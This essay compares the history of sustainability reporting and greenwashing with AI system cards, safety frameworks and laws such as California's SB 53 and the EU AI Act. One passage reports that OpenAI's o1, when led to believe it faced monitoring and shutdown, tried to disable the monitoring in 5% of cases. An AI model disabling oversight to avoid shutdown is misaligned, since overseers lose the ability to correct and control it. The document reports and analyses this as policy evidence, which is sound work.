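# Voluntary sustainability reporting and greenwashing as a precedent for AI safety reports

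## The two kinds of report and what the comparison claims

A sustainability report is a company's published account of its environmental and social effects and risks. It covers the greenhouse gases the company emits, the conditions in its own and its suppliers' factories, and its targets and progress towards them. Investors call this field ESG, short for "environmental, social and governance". Companies first published these reports voluntarily, using templates that non-profits and investor groups had written. Governments later made much of this reporting compulsory, but in 2025 and 2026 legislators and courts withdrew or blocked some of these requirements.

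AI developers now publish comparable documents. Companies usually release a new model with a system card that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Several companies also have standing policies on what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. These documents also began as voluntary, and a few laws now require them. Researchers, investors and officials have looked to sustainability reporting as a precedent, partly for its methods and partly as a warning, because it has a long history of greenwashing, which is communication that makes a company's environmental record look better than it is.

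### Sustainability reports and their frameworks

Most sustainability reports follow a reporting framework, a shared template for their contents. A report written to the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) standards covers the company's activities, governance and policies, and explains how the company chose its material topics, meaning those important enough to report. For each topic, it gives commitments, actions, targets and indicators. The main climate indicators are tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions, divided into three groups. Scope 1 emissions come from the company's own operations, Scope 2 from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 from its suppliers and customers. A carmaker counts emissions from its factory boilers under Scope 1 and emissions from the petrol its customers burn under Scope 3.

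GRI is the oldest of the five frameworks that matter most here. Two non-profits, CERES and the Tellus Institute, founded it in Boston in 1997 with the involvement of the UN Environment Programme. According to GRI's *Who we are*, the founders wanted to hold companies to principles of environmental conduct, and later the aim expanded to include social, economic and governance matters. GRI issued its first Guidelines in 2000 and replaced them with formal Standards in 2016. Under its test of materiality, a company should report its most significant effects on the economy, the environment and people, whether or not they change its profits. Reports of this type serve civil society groups, governments and academics more than shareholders.

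Later frameworks focused on investors. CDP, founded in 2000 as the Carbon Disclosure Project, is a non-profit that sends companies an environmental questionnaire on investors' behalf. Because CDP writes the questions, a company has less room to decide which topics are material. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), also a non-profit, started in 2011. According to SASB's *Governance archive*, its mission was to help companies give investors industry-specific, financially material information. In 2018 it published standards for 77 industries.

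The Financial Stability Board, through which the large economies coordinate financial regulation, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) in 2015 to write voluntary recommendations for companies reporting to investors, lenders and insurers (Governance Intelligence, *IFRS Foundation takes over climate-related disclosure monitoring from TCFD*, 2023). The task force focused mainly on how climate change might affect a company's finances. It published its recommendations in 2017 under four headings (governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets), which later frameworks have largely kept.

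By then companies faced what the IFRS Foundation calls an "alphabet soup" of initiatives. The foundation, which oversees the accounting standards that most countries use, announced a new International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) in November 2021 and absorbed SASB's parent body in August 2022. The ISSB launched its first two standards, IFRS S1 and S2, on 26 June 2023. They incorporate the recommendations of the TCFD, which has since disbanded. An ISSB report is for investors and lenders, and covers whatever could reasonably affect the company's cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital.

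Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, states the idea the tests share, which is that a fact is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could influence the decisions of the report's main readers. What a report must contain therefore depends on who those readers are. Suppose a factory drains the wells of a village that has no legal claim against it. The damage is reportable under GRI's test, but it may not be under the ISSB's unless the company expects a lawsuit, a boycott or a water shortage of its own. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive applies both tests, an approach known as double materiality. The same problem is more serious for AI, because a grave accident would mostly harm people who own no shares in the developer.

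### AI safety reports

The term "AI safety report" covers several kinds of document. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, dates the model card to a 2019 proposal by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, and Meta's introduction of "system cards" to February 2022. Developers now use the two names loosely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers now commonly publish the results of pre-release tests in such a card, with basic details of how they trained the model and its possible limitations.

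Two of Anthropic's cards from 2025 show what the cards contain and how a reader could check one against the next. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need "ASL-3 safeguards". At the time, Anthropic required those safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Three months later, in the card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that it had added the safeguards because it could not rule out the need for them.

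Other developers' cards from the period also include facts that a company would not choose to advertise. OpenAI disclosed that its o1 model, when led to believe that it was being monitored and faced shutdown, tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. Google wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for assisting cyberattacks. These cards lack a common unit. One developer reports a percentage of test runs, another reports an alert level, and a third says that it cannot rule something out, so readers cannot add up or rank the results as they can tonnes of carbon dioxide.

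The term "ASL-3" comes from a different type of document, Anthropic's safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework sets the threshold, and the system card reports where a given model stands relative to it. The two documents resemble a published emissions target and the yearly emissions figure, except that a safety framework can commit a company to hold back a product.

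Governments encouraged these documents before requiring them. In July 2023, seven leading developers promised the White House that they would publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses of their significant new models. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues note that the Seoul text also provides for companies to share more detail with trusted actors, such as their home governments. Neither text contains a penalty for breaking these commitments.

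The Group of Seven went further and commissioned a template. Its Hiroshima Process, begun under Japan's presidency in 2023, produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, built a questionnaire around the code's 11 actions and launched it in February 2025 (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). Companies answer voluntarily and nobody verifies the answers. The first analysis covered 20 organisations, and the OECD now counts 25 reports from that round. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's article on the results, reports that participants asked for more structured guidance to make reports comparable but objected strongly to any ranking, which they thought could penalise honesty. Investors read sustainability reports largely to compare companies, so this objection is a problem for anyone who hopes the questionnaire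 will play the role in AI that the GRI plays in sustainability reporting.

Version 2.0 followed in May 2026, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or deploy them. The OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it, among them OpenAI, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google were not on the list, though both had committed to the first round, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). A company could still complete this version without naming any AI risk it faces, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmitigated?*, a study of what large companies disclose about AI risk.

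The two kinds of report also have different readers. Partnership on AI rates civil society and labour groups as the primary audience of voluntary sustainability reports, and regulators, insurers and business customers as marginal. For system cards, it ranks regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers first, and investors and civil society second. Specialist readers ought to make crude embellishment riskier, but they are less of a safeguard against omission, because an expert cannot assess a test that the developer left out.

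### Greenwashing, safetywashing and AI washing

Ong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust ESG Analysis Against Greenwashing Risks*, count misleading and exaggerated claims as greenwashing, along with fabricated ones. The form that matters most for reports is selective disclosure, in which a company publishes favourable facts and withholds unfavourable ones, so that true statements leave a false impression. For example, a carmaker that published only its Scope 1 and Scope 2 figures could be accurate but leave out most of its emissions.

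Writers on AI risk have adapted both the idea of greenwashing and the word itself. The forum post *Safetywashing* opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron, which spends little on its upkeep and many millions on television advertisements about it. The post acknowledges that greenwashing often does some good, as with hotel signs that discourage guests from having their towels washed. An action can therefore be useful without supporting the impression a company uses it to create.

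From here on, safetywashing means presenting work or documents as evidence of AI safety when they do not show it. Usage of the term is not settled. *Beware safety-washing*, another forum post, closely follows the greenwashing model, treating safety-washing as misleading people. The paper *Safety Washing* uses the term for cases where current tests systematically overestimate language models' safety, which can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

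Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, defines "AI washing" as exaggerating or falsely claiming AI capabilities for reputation or money. Suvrat Dhanorkar, who studies corporate sustainability, gives an example in Katie Couric Media's *Companies Are Hyping AI the Same Way They Talked Up Sustainability*: the shoe company Allbirds announced a vague pivot to AI in April 2026, and its share price rose by 600%. AI washing differs from safetywashing, in which a developer overstates how well it controls its product and may have reason to play down what the product can do. The two overlap slightly, since Elsayed's typology of AI washing also includes ethics pledges with no policy, board or audits behind them.

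### Three claims in one comparison

People who cite sustainability reporting as a precedent may mean that AI safety reports are following the same legal path, that they have the same faults, or that the same remedies would work. Each claim could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Saeri and colleagues give the fullest account of the path from voluntary reporting to law. They describe climate reporting as moving from inconsistent voluntary disclosure to systematic measurement, then to a common framework and finally to a mandate, and they place corporate disclosure of AI risk at the start of that process. Their sample of 200 of the world's largest listed companies leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the main authors of system cards but were not publicly listed when the researchers drew it. Those developers are already subject to a reporting law, California's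 SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, which announced the expanded bill in July 2025, presented it as a way to codify the developers' voluntary agreements. SB 53 became law six years after the first model cards, whereas Dhanorkar estimates that sustainability reporting took more than 25 years to get from a first framework to mandatory standards. If the parallel is close, we should also expect a retreat like the backlash against ESG. In ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors*, climate finance adviser Dan Firger blames that backlash partly on frameworks that drifted from financial questions into broader social and political ones.

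We might expect AI safety reports to have the same faults as sustainability reports because, in both fields, companies choose what to publish about themselves and outsiders have trouble checking it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about AI systems rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, or whether negative findings "were softened or withheld". That is a reason to look for selective disclosure, but it isn't proof, and the admissions in the 2025 cards are some evidence against it. Proof would require comparing what developers publish with what they do. Sustainability researchers can at least compare a company's prose with its emissions, but AI has no universally accepted metric of that sort, according to Firger's article.

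Most of the interest is in remedies. In *AI-Related Risk*, Witzel and Bhargava argued for an ESG-based approach to oversight as early as August 2023. Partnership on AI wants companies to report on AI in their existing financial and sustainability reports, because the GRI, ISSB and European standards have no topic for it. Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a small core of AI risks, plus others that depend on their sector and role. They adapt this arrangement partly from the emissions scopes and sector-specific climate standards. Firger advises investors to argue from financial materiality, because that case holds up better in a hostile political climate. That may be right, but it would also tend to leave out harms to outsiders, which are the main reason for wanting AI safety reports.

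AI safety reports could follow precedents other than sustainability reporting. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) draws mainly on the reports social media companies publish, and recommends targeted questions over the open-ended ones in model cards.

The California Report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, uses the fossil-fuel industry as a case, alongside tobacco, but it discusses the industry's hidden research rather than its sustainability reports. Bommasani and colleagues write that from the 1960s to the 1980s energy companies modelled global warming well while stressing uncertainty in public. They put the accuracy of ExxonMobil's projections at 63% to 83%. They conclude that governments should verify industry's claims through independent assessors, but they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share the oil companies' motives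 or will follow the same course. The case therefore supports outside checks on what a developer knows. It offers little evidence about whether a better reporting template would have helped, since the companies had the findings and chose not to publish them.

Brundage and colleagues make a similar recommendation because companies in other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework". They want auditors with secure access to non-public information. Dhanorkar asks for four things at once: common standards, a duty to judge and disclose material effects, third-party verification, and penalties. His evidence for penalties is the weakest part of the argument. He cites the more than $30 billion that Volkswagen's emissions scandal cost the company and the billions that BP paid after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. But Volkswagen paid for cheating on regulatory tests and BP paid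 for spilling oil, not for misleading sustainability reports.

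## How sustainability reporting became compulsory and was then cut back

The European Union has tried three of Dhanorkar's four proposals on a large scale. By the end of 2022, its legislators had enacted common standards, a duty to judge and disclose material effects, and checks by outside auditors. In February 2026, they released about 90% of the companies from those duties. In the United States, the federal rule never took effect, and an appeals court has now blocked much of what California enacted. Meanwhile, other countries have been writing the ISSB's investor-focused standards into law.

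### Europe's two directives

The EU's first general mandate was the Non-Financial Reporting Directive (NFRD) of 2014, which first applied to the 2017 financial year. It covered listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees, about 11,700 in all. Each had to publish a yearly statement on the environment, its workforce, human rights and corruption that covered its policies and their results, its main risks and some relevant indicators.

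The NFRD let companies follow GRI, another framework or none at all, and a company could go without a policy on a subject if it explained why. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines in 2017 and a climate supplement in 2019, but neither was binding. Auditors only had to check that the statement existed, although national governments could require more.

When legislators replaced the NFRD, they set out its failings in the new directive's recitals, the reasons that precede the articles of an EU law. Many companies had omitted material facts, including some of their greenhouse gas emissions. Readers could not easily compare or rely on what companies did publish, and many companies whose data investors wanted did not have to report at all. The omissions are what we would expect, because the NFRD made the report compulsory but left most of its contents voluntary. A manager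 who chooses the framework and the indicators can comply without publishing the worst figures, and an auditor who checks only that the report exists won't notice that they are missing.

The replacement, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), became law in December 2022, and the Commission expected it to cover about 50,000 companies. It applied to every large company, listed or not, and to all but the smallest listed ones. A company counted as large if it passed two of three size thresholds, which since 2023 have been 250 employees, €50 million of turnover and €25 million of assets. Companies already under the NFRD, the "wave one" companies, reported first, on their 2024 financial year. Other large companies were to follow a year later, then small listed ones, and finally big groups from outside the EU.

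Managers also lost most of their freedom over the contents. In July 2023 the Commission adopted twelve European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), two general and ten on topics such as climate, pollution, the workforce, local communities and business conduct. The standards contained more than 1,000 data points, though a company could skip most of those on a topic it judged immaterial. Because the test was double materiality, the company could not leave out serious harm to outsiders. It also had to cover its value chain, meaning the suppliers and customers it depended on.

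An outside auditor then had to give an opinion on the report, a step known as assurance. The CSRD began with limited assurance, in which the auditor makes a modest set of checks and reports finding no sign of material error. The Commission had until October 2028 to adopt standards for reasonable assurance, which requires much more thorough checks, if it judged that feasible.

### Omnibus I

On 26 February 2025, the Commission proposed cutting back the CSRD while wave-one companies were still publishing their first reports, so no one could yet compare a full year of CSRD reports with the statements they replaced. In April 2025 legislators gave companies in the next two waves an extra two years, so that they would not start work on reports they might never have to publish. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on a final text on 9 December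 2025, according to JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*, and the Council gave final approval on 24 February 2026.

The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), usually called Omnibus I, requires reports only from companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million of turnover. The law firm Eubelius explains in *Omnibus I package* that a company must exceed both figures, whereas under the old rule it could miss one test and still count as large. A manufacturer with 3,000 employees and €300 million of turnover no longer has to report, and neither does a commodity trader with 900 employees and €20 billion of turnover. Whether a company is listed on a stock market no longer makes a difference.

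If about 90% of the original 50,000 companies have gone, roughly 5,000 remain, fewer than half the number covered by the NFRD, the EU's 2014 starting point. Those that remain must still report far more than the NFRD required. Wave-one companies that fall below the new thresholds can also stop reporting for 2025 and 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU to reduce sustainability reporting requirements for companies*. A group from outside the EU stays in scope if it has more than €450 million of turnover within the Union and a subsidiary or branch there with more than €200 million, so some large American companies will have to report in Europe regardless of US rules.

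Legislators also reduced what companies must report. The directive's recitals commit the Commission to revising the ESRS within six months of the law's entry into force on 18 March 2026. The Commission is to remove the least important data points, favour numbers over narrative where possible, and give clearer instructions on materiality so that auditors do not push companies to report unnecessary information. The revised standards cut the mandatory data points by over 60% but keep double materiality.

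The European Parliament and Council found that reporting companies had been sending disproportionate questionnaires down their value chains, including to small firms with no reporting duty. The new "value-chain cap" lets suppliers with 1,000 employees or fewer refuse to provide more than a voluntary standard specifies, and the reporting company may use estimates for the missing information. Companies can also leave out trade secrets, classified information and, in exceptional cases, facts whose publication would seriously harm their commercial position. Legislators also dropped the planned move to reasonable assurance and gave the Commission until July 2027 to write standards for limited assurance.

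Companies below the thresholds, including most of the 50,000, can choose whether to report, as companies could before 2014, but the Commission is to provide them with a voluntary standard. According to Grant Thornton's *EU Council signs off on agreement to simplify sustainability reporting* (2026), the directive includes a review clause under which legislators could widen the scope again.

### Two explanations of the European retreat

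The Commission justified the cutback on grounds of cost and competitiveness. It had promised to reduce reporting burdens, and the recitals cite the report *The future of European competitiveness*, which called the sustainability framework "a major source of regulatory burden" and asked for more attention to company size. The Commission argued that the largest companies have the greatest effects on people and the environment and can best absorb the cost of reporting, while smaller companies pay proportionately more for less informative reports. The recitals also present the new thresholds as compatible with the aims of the European Green Deal, the EU's climate programme, and not as a change in climate policy.

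The complaint about questionnaires is the most persuasive part of the case for the cuts. Exempting small suppliers by law does them little good if every large customer sends them a form. But the value-chain cap alone addresses that problem, and it would have worked with a much lower threshold. The argument from size is weaker, because neither headcount nor turnover measures environmental harm. A cement works can emit far more than an accountancy firm with ten times its staff. The wish to spare small businesses also doesn't explain why legislators exempted companies with 900 or 3,000 employees.

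Transparency International EU, the Brussels office of the anti-corruption group, offers a different explanation. Its study *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) analyses published lobbying meetings and argues that a narrow set of companies shaped the law. Its main evidence is a closed roundtable that the Commission held on 6 February 2025 in place of a public consultation. Businesses and their associations made up at least two-thirds of the 110 organisations on the list of participants, and only 13 described themselves as non-governmental organisations. The participants came from 12 of the 27 member states, and organisations linked to the United States outnumbered those from most EU countries. The Commission did not publish the list, which Transparency International obtained 17 months later through a formal request for documents.

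The meeting records of the two politicians who led the work show a similar pattern. Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis was in charge of simplification, and Jörgen Warborn steered the law through Parliament. Organisations representing small and medium-sized businesses accounted for less than 4% of the meetings that the two men and Dombrovskis's staff held, although relief for small businesses was a main reason given for the law. Non-governmental organisations accounted for less than 10%. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared the proposal.

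These figures show who had access, but not who influenced the text. Large companies might have asked for what the Commission already wanted to do. Kergueno and colleagues come closest to showing influence when they cite a remark by ExxonMobil, which met Dombrovskis the day before the roundtable and later claimed that a law had been "modified because of our advocacy". But that law was the EU's due diligence directive, not the CSRD. The directive requires companies to look for and address harm in their supply chains, and Omnibus I weakened it too. Companies may also overstate their influence when describing their lobbying.

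Both accounts could be true, since a costly law can attract well-connected opponents. The procedural criticism is stronger than the one based on meeting counts, because it bears on the Commission's own argument. According to Kergueno and colleagues, roundtables of this type replaced both impact assessments and public consultations. An impact assessment would have compared the savings with the value of the information readers would lose. Without one, the claim that the cuts were proportionate depends on the word of the Commission, which proposed them, and of the companies that stood to save money.

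### The American rule that never took effect

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, adopted a climate disclosure rule on 6 March 2024. The rule would have required listed companies to describe climate risks material to their business and to record certain costs of severe weather in the notes to their accounts. Larger companies would also have had to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions where material. The SEC had proposed in 2022 to include Scope 3 emissions for many companies, but dropped this after heavy opposition.

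Opponents sued anyway. *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, an accounting paper, recounts that the SEC suspended the rule on 4 April 2024, less than a month after adopting it, to let the courts review it. After the presidency changed hands, the SEC's acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, called the rule "deeply flawed" in February 2025, and the agency stopped defending it in court the next month. The court put the case on hold until the SEC either defended the rule or reconsidered it.

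In June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the rule (Baker Tilly, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Climate Disclosure Rules*). Public pension managers objected because they could not always get the information elsewhere (Chemnick 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). A coalition of state financial officers welcomed the proposal. Rescission would save public companies an estimated total of more than $7.9 billion that they would otherwise have spent under the rule (West Kentucky Star, *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission*).

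*SEC Climate Disclosure Rule Heads for Rescission as California's Reporting Deadline Arrives* (Duman, 2026) reports that the comment period closed on 3 August. The rescission was still a proposal in late August. An American agency has to give reasons for repealing a rule, just as it does for adopting one, so the repeal may also end up in court. Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* reports that investor advocates question the repeal's legality. The dispute makes little practical difference to companies in the meantime, since none has ever had to report under the rule.

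The SEC's position is weak partly because of the election and partly because of American law. *The Divergence of Mandatory Climate Disclosure*, which compares the EU and US systems, notes that the EU's founding treaty requires legislators to consider environmental protection in every policy, including financial regulation. The SEC may act only to protect investors, keep markets efficient and help companies raise capital. It therefore had to defend each climate disclosure as useful to shareholders, and critics could portray anything broader as environmental policy made by the wrong agency. The Environmental Protection Agency is responsible for environmental policy, but it too has moved to cut back disclosure, proposing to end federal greenhouse gas reporting, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

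### California and the First Amendment

California had acted before the SEC. On 7 October 2023 Governor Newsom signed two laws that made it the first state to require climate reports from large companies, including private ones. SB 253, by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote the AI law SB 53, applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. They must report Scope 1 and 2 emissions starting in 2026 and were to add Scope 3 starting in 2027. SB 261 applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and requires a report every two years on climate-related financial risks, modelled on the TCFD's recommendations. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) estimates that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

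The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, and other business groups sued in January 2024. A district judge dismissed two of their three claims, leaving the claim that the laws violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech and limits the government's power to make people speak. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph* accused the legislature of openly using compelled speech to shame and pressure companies. In August 2025, the judge refused to block either law during the case. That November, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused SB 261 weeks before the first risk reports were due, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025) describes. It left SB 253 in force.

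The court issued its full ruling in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on 9 November 2026, one day before companies had to file their first emissions reports. The outcome depended largely on whether the judges classified each report as commercial speech. American courts protect commercial speech, such as advertising, less strongly than other speech. A law that compels it usually faces intermediate scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest without going much further than it needs to. A law that compels other speech generally faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must then show that it has a compelling interest and that no less intrusive measure would serve it.

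Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, classified Scope 1 and 2 emissions figures as commercial speech. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), she reasoned that the figures are facts about a company's own operations and are relevant to investors' dealings with it. She compared them to product warnings, because high emissions may signal a greater risk of poor returns. A company that reports them does not have to accept blame for climate change or endorse the state's policy.

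The court accepted two of California's three reasons for the law. It agreed that the state had a substantial interest in giving investors accurate data and in reducing emissions, and it credited studies that found emissions cuts of about 7% to 8% under similar mandates. It rejected the third reason, that some companies mislead consumers with green advertising and climate pledges. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges found no proof that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people. They also did not think it inherently misleading for a company to promote a green brand while lobbying against climate laws. California may therefore compel these reports to inform investors and reduce emissions, but on this record it could not do so as a remedy for greenwashing.

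The majority treated Scope 3 differently because it concerns what suppliers and customers do. They considered this too remote from the company's own operations to be commercial speech, so they applied strict scrutiny, and the requirement failed. A company would have to collect the data from other firms or estimate it from industry averages, and the court thought neither method accurate enough to justify compulsion when voluntary reporting or the state's own estimates were available. Morrison Foerster adds that California had offered no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions. The stricter test mattered a great deal, since the same judges had rejected the argument that the state should make its own estimates for Scope 1 and 2.

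The court's view that Scope 3 matters little to investors is open to doubt. The ISSB's climate standard, written for investors, requires Scope 3 figures, and EDF (2026), an environmental group that supports the California laws, reports that nearly 70% of S&P 500 companies already publish them. That figure also suggests that many companies will report Scope 3 without a law, but those that don't will probably include some of the companies with the most to hide. A carmaker could now comply fully with SB 253 without reporting most of its emissions.

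All three judges agreed that SB 261 was likely unconstitutional. To describe its climate risks, a company has to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and judge how climate change should alter its strategy. The court called these "value-laden" judgements on a "politically fraught" subject (Stempel 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). The judges suggested that the state could publicise existing reports or reward companies for making them. The ruling is consistent with *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit found that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they handle categories of content such as hate speech. The distinction between facts and judgements may matter for AI laws too. In 2026 the AI developer xAI was asking the Ninth Circuit to block a California law on disclosing training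 data, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

The court decided only which claims are likely to succeed. The district court still has to hear the full case and decide whether the rest of SB 253 can remain in force without the Scope 3 requirement. If it cannot, Scope 1 and 2 reporting could be blocked too. The Chamber plans to seek permanent injunctions, and Judge Mark Bennett, who dissented in part, would have blocked both laws already. But the state can bring better evidence at trial, and Morrison Foerster notes that the legislature could pass a revised law in 2027.

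Cost drove the European cuts and free speech drove the Californian ones, but both cut heavily into reporting on suppliers and customers, and both favoured numbers over narrative. Figures that a company can measure within its own operations have survived best. Critics of corporate prose may welcome the emphasis on numbers, but many companies have their largest effects outside their own operations.

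### The spread of the ISSB standards

Outside the United States, the law has mostly moved towards compulsory reporting. *The SEC Steps Back From Climate Rules*, by G&Institute, a consultancy that advises companies on sustainability reporting, contrasts this continued movement with the American retreat. Jurisdictions are making the change mainly through the ISSB's two standards. By June 2025, the IFRS Foundation counted 36 jurisdictions that had adopted or otherwise used the standards, or were completing the steps to do so.

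The governments in that count have made very different commitments. Turkey made reporting under the standards compulsory for larger companies from 2024. Australia began with its biggest companies in 2025 and requires only the climate part. Brazil set 2026 as the first compulsory year for listed companies, and Japan plans to start with its most valuable listed companies in the financial year ending in March 2027. Some governments have slowed down. Canada's securities regulators paused work on a mandatory climate rule in April 2025. That August, Singapore kept Scope 1 and 2 reporting for listed companies but gave the smaller ones more time for the rest.

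Adoption of the ISSB standards partly offsets the cutbacks, but it does not replace what Europe has cut, because those standards do not use double materiality. Tens of thousands of companies that the CSRD would have required to report harm to outsiders can now choose whether to do so.

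## How AI safety reports became compulsory

AI developers first became subject to reporting requirements while EU institutions were deciding how many companies to exempt from sustainability reporting. The EU's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, on 2 August 2025. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and New York and Illinois had similar laws by July 2026.

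### What California requires

SB 53 replaced a more ambitious bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and noted that it relied on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. Legislators gave their reasons for the act in its opening findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. The major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". EU legislators had made much the same complaint about the sustainability statements that the NFRD already required.

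The act covers "frontier developers", those that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up that trains such a model but has little revenue must publish basic facts about it, such as its release date and intended uses, but does not have to publish risk assessments. The act's fines apply only to large developers, so a start-up that fails to publish even the basic facts faces no penalty under the act.

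The other requirements depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

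This materiality test, like GRI's, concerns a developer's effects on the outside world. The act even specifies that a fall in share value does not count as property damage. But the threshold is extremely high. Suppose a model gave thousands of people bad medical advice and each was harmed separately. No single incident would reach 50 victims, and the advice would not fit any of the listed types of conduct, so the developer would not have to report the harm.

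A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework on ten subjects. The subjects include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using its models internally. The act does not set the thresholds. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

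A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement, so developers did not have to create a new document, unlike many European companies when the ESRS took effect.

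The state also receives documents that the public does not see, because they are exempt from its public records law. Large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

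Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. No official has to approve a redaction first.

The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban could cover some selective disclosure, since a true statement can mislead by what it omits. It is less useful against a developer that never ran a potentially embarrassing test and does not mention the subject. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation.

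SB 53 resembles the NFRD in that the law requires the document but the company decides most of its content. It goes further than either EU directive on sustainability reporting because a large AI developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. Under the CSRD, a company that misses its emissions target has to report its progress but commits no offence. SB 53 therefore gives published commitments some legal force, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to make fewer of them.

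### What Europe requires

The AI Act sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models. All providers must, among other things, publish a summary of each model's training data. They must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

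A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories to that chapter write a safety framework and, for each model, a report that resembles a detailed system card, and they send both to the AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The code also commits signatories to describe how they intend a model to behave, according to a policy brief by Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation.

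European officials therefore receive more information than the European public does. California requires developers to publish the main document on their websites and send the state a smaller confidential supplement. Developers rarely write a separate public card for each place they release a model, so Europeans can probably learn more from the disclosures California requires than from those their own law requires.

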